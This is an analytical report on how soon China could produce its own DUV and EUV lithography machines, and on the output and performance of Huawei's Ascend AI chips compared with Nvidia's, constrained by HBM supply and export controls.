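Forecasts for Chinese lithography seem to differ by more than a decade, partly because they concern different milestones. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has put China 10 to 15 years behind (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) includes separate forecasts for DUV and EUV by the bank UBS. The head of Zeiss's chip business said in 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家！* (2026) that 15 years was a reasonable assumption for a Chinese EUV machine, but admitted that outsiders can't easily tell how far Chinese teams have got.

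| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China catches up with the current state of the art | 10–15 years |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Domestic DUV machines in large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 |
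| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Domestic EUV machines in large-scale use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| UBS | September 2026 | A viable EUV machine | After 2036 |
| Head of Zeiss's chip business | September 2026 | A Chinese EUV machine | About 2041 |

Several of these forecasts could be right at once. Patel expects "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but ASML's own machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so factories could still be waiting for commercial ones in the late 2030s. UBS gives an earlier date for DUV than the AI Futures Project does, but UBS is predicting when China will build the machines in volume, while the AI Futures Project is predicting when chipmakers will use them at scale for 7 nm chips. The latter is much harder, because multipatterning demands very precise alignment.

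UBS based its view on Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which it judged comparable to where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. This evidence is indirect. People working on a secret project have good reason not to publish patents, and these patents don't cover the mirrors, where the Shenzhen team is having the most trouble.

The think tank RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have also collected predictions. The AI Futures Project finds them useful but thinks they depend too much on how the questions are worded. For example, Metaculus asks about a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might qualify many years before a factory could use it.

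### Using ASML's history as a guide

The AI Futures Project starts from a base rate, meaning how long the same task took before. Its method is to find the point in ASML's past that matches China's position today, and then add the time ASML needed from there:

China's date = China's starting year + (ASML's finishing year − ASML's matching year)

It matches the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, so at the same pace China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. Counting from 2006 to 2019, when chipmakers first used EUV commercially at 7 nm, gives 2038.

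A second calculation assumes China will take as long as the whole industry did. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with a consortium of companies and took 23 years to reach 5 nm production. At that pace, China would get there in 2038 if its effort began with the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, or around 2044 if it began with Huawei's serious involvement around 2021.

For DUV, the group matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 machines, a lag of 18 years. ASML released a machine capable of 7 nm production in 2015, and TSMC was using such machines commercially by 2018. With the same lag, China would reach these milestones in 2033 and 2036. The industry-wide version of the estimate gives a wider range of 2032 to 2038.

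An estimate based on ASML's timeline relies on the only company that has succeeded in commercializing EUV. Nikon and Canon failed to produce a commercial EUV machine despite their long experience with lithography, so ASML's record may make the task look easier than it is. The estimate also depends heavily on which year of ASML's history is matched to China's progress. The Shenzhen prototype relied on salvaged parts and had not printed a working chip when its existence became public, so ASML's 2001 prototype might be a fairer match than the machines it shipped in 2006. If China took as long as the 18 years between ASML's 2001 prototype and the first commercial EUV chips in 2019, its own first commercial EUV chips would come in 2043.

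On the other hand, China knows that EUV works and broadly how it works. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, so China can start with tin. China has also hired people who built the original machines, and has repeatedly hacked ASML and related institutions. Money is less of a constraint than it was for ASML's suppliers, who needed a business case for each investment. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. AI could also help, especially with simulation and the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, though engineers would still have to test materials and parts physically.

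The forecast already includes some of this advantage. Recruits and published research helped China, which started its programme in 2019, build a light-producing prototype by 2025, and the forecast starts from that prototype. Most of the remaining work is the slow process of making the machine reliable, which ASML did with help from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. SMIC has less experience than those companies had, and if its yields are low, it has fewer good wafers to test on. Chinese suppliers are also weaker. Even for DUV machines, they hold less than 1 percent of the market for light-sensitive coatings, and they have barely begun work on coatings for EUV.

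ASML took 12 to 14 years to go from shipping its first EUV machines to commercial EUV production. If China took half as long, it would get there in about 2031 or 2032. To get there by 2030, it would have to do the same work in five years. That seems very unlikely without a breakthrough that nobody outside China has seen, but the early 2030s can't be ruled out.

News since June 2026 is consistent with slightly faster progress on DUV. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine comparable to ASML's 2009 model in 2027, and Aishengna started production in 2026. Gaining a year doesn't change the forecast much, and the machines are still unproven. Intel already uses ASML's next generation of EUV machines in volume production, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, so a Chinese factory with standard EUV machines in 2038 would still be well behind.

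### Keeping the imported machines running

Until Chinese lithography machines are good enough, SMIC's output depends on the ASML machines it already has and any more it can buy. The Dutch government still licenses some sales, including those of the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model that can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning. These machines also need repairs and software updates.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China as well as repairs and support for those already there, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Netherlands, Japan and other allies would have 150 days to align their own rules with it. After that, Washington could impose controls on foreign machines that contain American technology.

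The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. By then, negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines with a requirement that it get US permission. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise".

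Blocking servicing could hurt China sooner than banning sales, because it would affect machines that are making chips now. It is hard to predict how much damage this would do. Chinese engineers have been taking ASML machines apart for years and might keep many of them running, though probably with more breakdowns and worse yields. Aishengna's first 25 machines could not replace the imported ones.

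### Do export controls speed China up?

Critics argue that the controls speed up the independence they are meant to prevent. The best evidence comes from machines that etch and deposit material. The Chinese memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the US restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories equipped mainly with Chinese tools, TrendForce reports. James adds that China's toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition, but the comparison is weak because KLA mainly sells inspection machines.

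The same could happen in lithography. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on an inferior Chinese machine, and without those wafers the Chinese toolmaker can't improve. A ban would give the toolmaker customers. Analysts see little danger to ASML's dominance from China's DUV machines unless the US intervenes (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*).

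Supporters reply that the controls still buy time. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without foreign machines China probably could not make its own chips "for years to come". His claim is too strong if it includes the older chips China can make with domestic tools, but it is more plausible for advanced ones. Foreign etching and deposition tools were also easier to replace than lithography machines, because Chinese companies already had working products and mostly needed customers. They still lack some essential parts for lithography machines.

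The argument that export controls speed up China's own development is strongest for DUV machines, because China can still buy them. It has never had access to EUV machines, so it already has a strong reason to build its own, and tighter DUV controls would add little to that. Those controls might even slow EUV work by leaving SMIC with fewer advanced wafers for testing. A ban on DUV sales could plausibly bring forward the date when Chinese machines can make 7 nm chips at scale, perhaps to the early 2030s. Until then, Chinese foundries would have fewer machines than they would without a ban.

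## How many AI chips can Huawei make, and how good are they?

Huawei announces the speed of its Ascend chips years in advance but says little about how many it makes. Outside estimates of that number depend mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get.

### The Ascend roadmap

An AI model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece (decode). Memory speed matters more in decode because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits decode and training.

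Eric Xu announced both versions and two successors in September 2025, in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). A year later Huawei brought the 960 forward, as TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The table gives computing power in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of calculations a second, using 8-bit numbers (FP8). The chips run twice as fast with 4-bit numbers (FP4), which are less precise.

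| Chip | Date set in 2025 | Date set in 2026 | Computing power (FP8) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | Unchanged | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Unchanged | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 960DT in Q1 2027, 960PR in Q3 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s (960DT) |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |

The memory figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

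Huawei brought the chip forward but shrank the system it plans to build from it. Xu had promised a machine with 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the new version has 4,096. Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？* (2026) blame shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. According to 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026), the system goes on sale in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, so customers who want a complete machine will get it a few months earlier at most.

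### What had shipped by December 2026

Huawei has roughly kept to its schedule so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. In mid-November a data centre in southern China started up the first cluster of 950DTs, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and serves foreign customers.

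Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the older 910C, up from about 300 a year before. Each holds up to 384 chips. Systems built from the 950 were also in commercial use. But the one Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the 8,192 that Xu had promised for the end of 2026, and it is not clear that an 8,192-chip system has reached a customer.

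### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, does 1.98 PFLOPS at FP8. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much, though the 950DT version has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, compared with 2 for the 950, and has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

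Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, scores lower than the earlier 910C on total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire sees this as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier chips' dies. But a model that works in 8 bits should run faster on the 950, because the 910C can't natively calculate with 8-bit numbers and does about 0.78 PFLOPS with 16-bit ones.

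In late 2025 McGuire wrote that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the gap is growing from about 7 times to 17.5 times. Huawei's own figures imply that each chip in Nvidia's next rack would be about 17 times as powerful as an Ascend 950. Xu said that a full-size 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of that rack, but the system uses 8,192 chips and the rack uses 72.

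Huawei's new dates make the forecasts for 2027 too pessimistic. Nvidia's Rubin does about 35 PFLOPS at FP4, 17.5 times as much as Huawei's 950 but only about 9 times as much as the 960DT. Even so, the 960DT would do arithmetic no faster than an H100, which Nvidia began shipping about five years earlier.

Huawei may struggle to keep doubling performance. The 970 is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process should be only slightly denser. Epoch AI therefore expects most of the gain to come from larger dies, which lower yields, or from more dies in each package, which makes packaging failures more likely and more expensive.

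These comparisons use the manufacturers' specifications, and Huawei's chips tend to fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest about 80 percent.

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but memory bandwidth per dollar is the same. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's price was right before the increase, the B300 is now ahead on both measures.

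### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. A large model has to run on many chips at once, and the chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips with fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. In both systems, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, but each chip's link in Huawei's system is less than half as fast as in Nvidia's.

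Huawei links 8,192 chips by connecting 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups through a further layer of switches. Data for a distant chip has to cross links that many other chips are using. Epoch AI points out that the speed Huawei advertises is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, which may be much higher than the rate at which data reaches a distant chip. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show the difference.

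This design suits "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the parts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Other kinds of work send more data across the slow links and benefit less.

Huawei says its network lets a cluster of 100,000 chips use 35 percent of its theoretical computing power, up from 20 percent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). That would be a large improvement, but a similar claim from the same event was based on a simulation.

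Large systems also need many scarce chips. Xu's 8,192-chip machine uses the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of those in 2026, enough for about 39 machines.

### Can Chinese labs train models on Ascend?

Software affects how much of a chip's speed developers can use, and Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

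Huawei has since made CANN easier to use. Xu promised to release most of its code by the end of 2025 so that outside programmers could find and fix problems. The Ascend 950 also supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascends did not. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly if Chinese labs use it heavily, because Nvidia refined CUDA by fixing the problems its most demanding customers ran into.

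In a sign of progress, Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend and CANN (黄, 2026, *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*). But this is Huawei's own count, and it doesn't show how large the models were. Training a small model takes far fewer chips, so it is a much easier test than the one DeepSeek's R2 failed.

The Straits Times reported the same month that DeepSeek and other leading labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, and use more Chinese chips to run them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. This would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

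### Why memory limits output

Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts for its AI chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SMIC also makes dies for the 910C, so other 910Cs may not contain TSMC dies.

Huawei had stockpiled both processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, well above CSIS's figure of 2 million. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 export rule. More HBM arrived later, mounted on non-working chips.

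SMIC can replace the TSMC dies, but China has only begun to make HBM in volume. To make HBM, a manufacturer has to thin the memory dies, stack eight or more of them and connect them with tiny vertical channels. One bad die can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. As of September 2025, export controls had not stopped CXMT from buying the equipment for making the vertical channels from Japanese suppliers.

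CXMT is also catching up on quality. Huawei lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory as well as the 144 GB version. Epoch AI thinks the smaller one uses eight-die stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce than the twelve-die stacks in the larger one. The 950 is the first Ascend to use memory that Huawei designed itself, but Huawei has given few details about its production.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

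Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches it to the chips that can use it, and adds up the chips. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100), counting a 950 as about 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.79. The last column shows each row converted at these rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
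| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 2026 output, estimated by the same method, is 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. About 43 percent of Huawei's total depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

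Some of the inputs are better supported than others. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the overall total matches a Wall Street Journal report. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM. Its smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

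The estimate predates Huawei's new release dates for the 960, but the new dates may not change the outlook for 2027 much. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT but needs at least twice as much HBM, so as long as HBM is scarce, Huawei gets no more total computing power by using it in the newer chip.

Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast for 2026 looks far lower. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, so the two largely agree about CXMT but differ about other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and they excluded slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei built the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Huawei calls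 this memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the kind used in phones and laptops, judging by its speed and a purported photo of the chip.

### How far could Chinese memory take Huawei?

With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. It splits the gap into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

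In this forecast, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, growth in China's memory supply cuts the HBM gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so Nvidia's output is still about 100 times as large. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

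The 1 percent figure leaves out chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. The 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no plan for more chips with slower memory in Huawei's roadmap, but the revised roadmap includes a 960PR. If that chip also uses slower memory, Huawei could make considerably more chips from Chinese parts than the HBM forecast suggests.

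Epoch AI also works out an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

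### The case for optimism

Nvidia's worldwide output is a harsh standard for Huawei, because Nvidia can't sell most of it in China. Its Blackwell chips, including the B300, are not directly available there. Chinese companies that want to buy new chips legally often have to choose between Huawei, its Chinese rivals and older Nvidia models. Demand for Huawei's chips exceeds its output, even after it raised prices.

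The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing power for running models. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output measured by bandwidth is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, about three times its share of computing power. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that better packaging, networking and software are also narrowing the effective gap.

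Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. McGuire reports that Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 in 2026, though its best chip at the time had 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so including its Chinese rivals would raise the country's 2026 total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But these rivals also need HBM, and Epoch AI expects them to take a growing share of CXMT's supply.

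China could still get more computing power from imports than from Huawei. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in a year. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.
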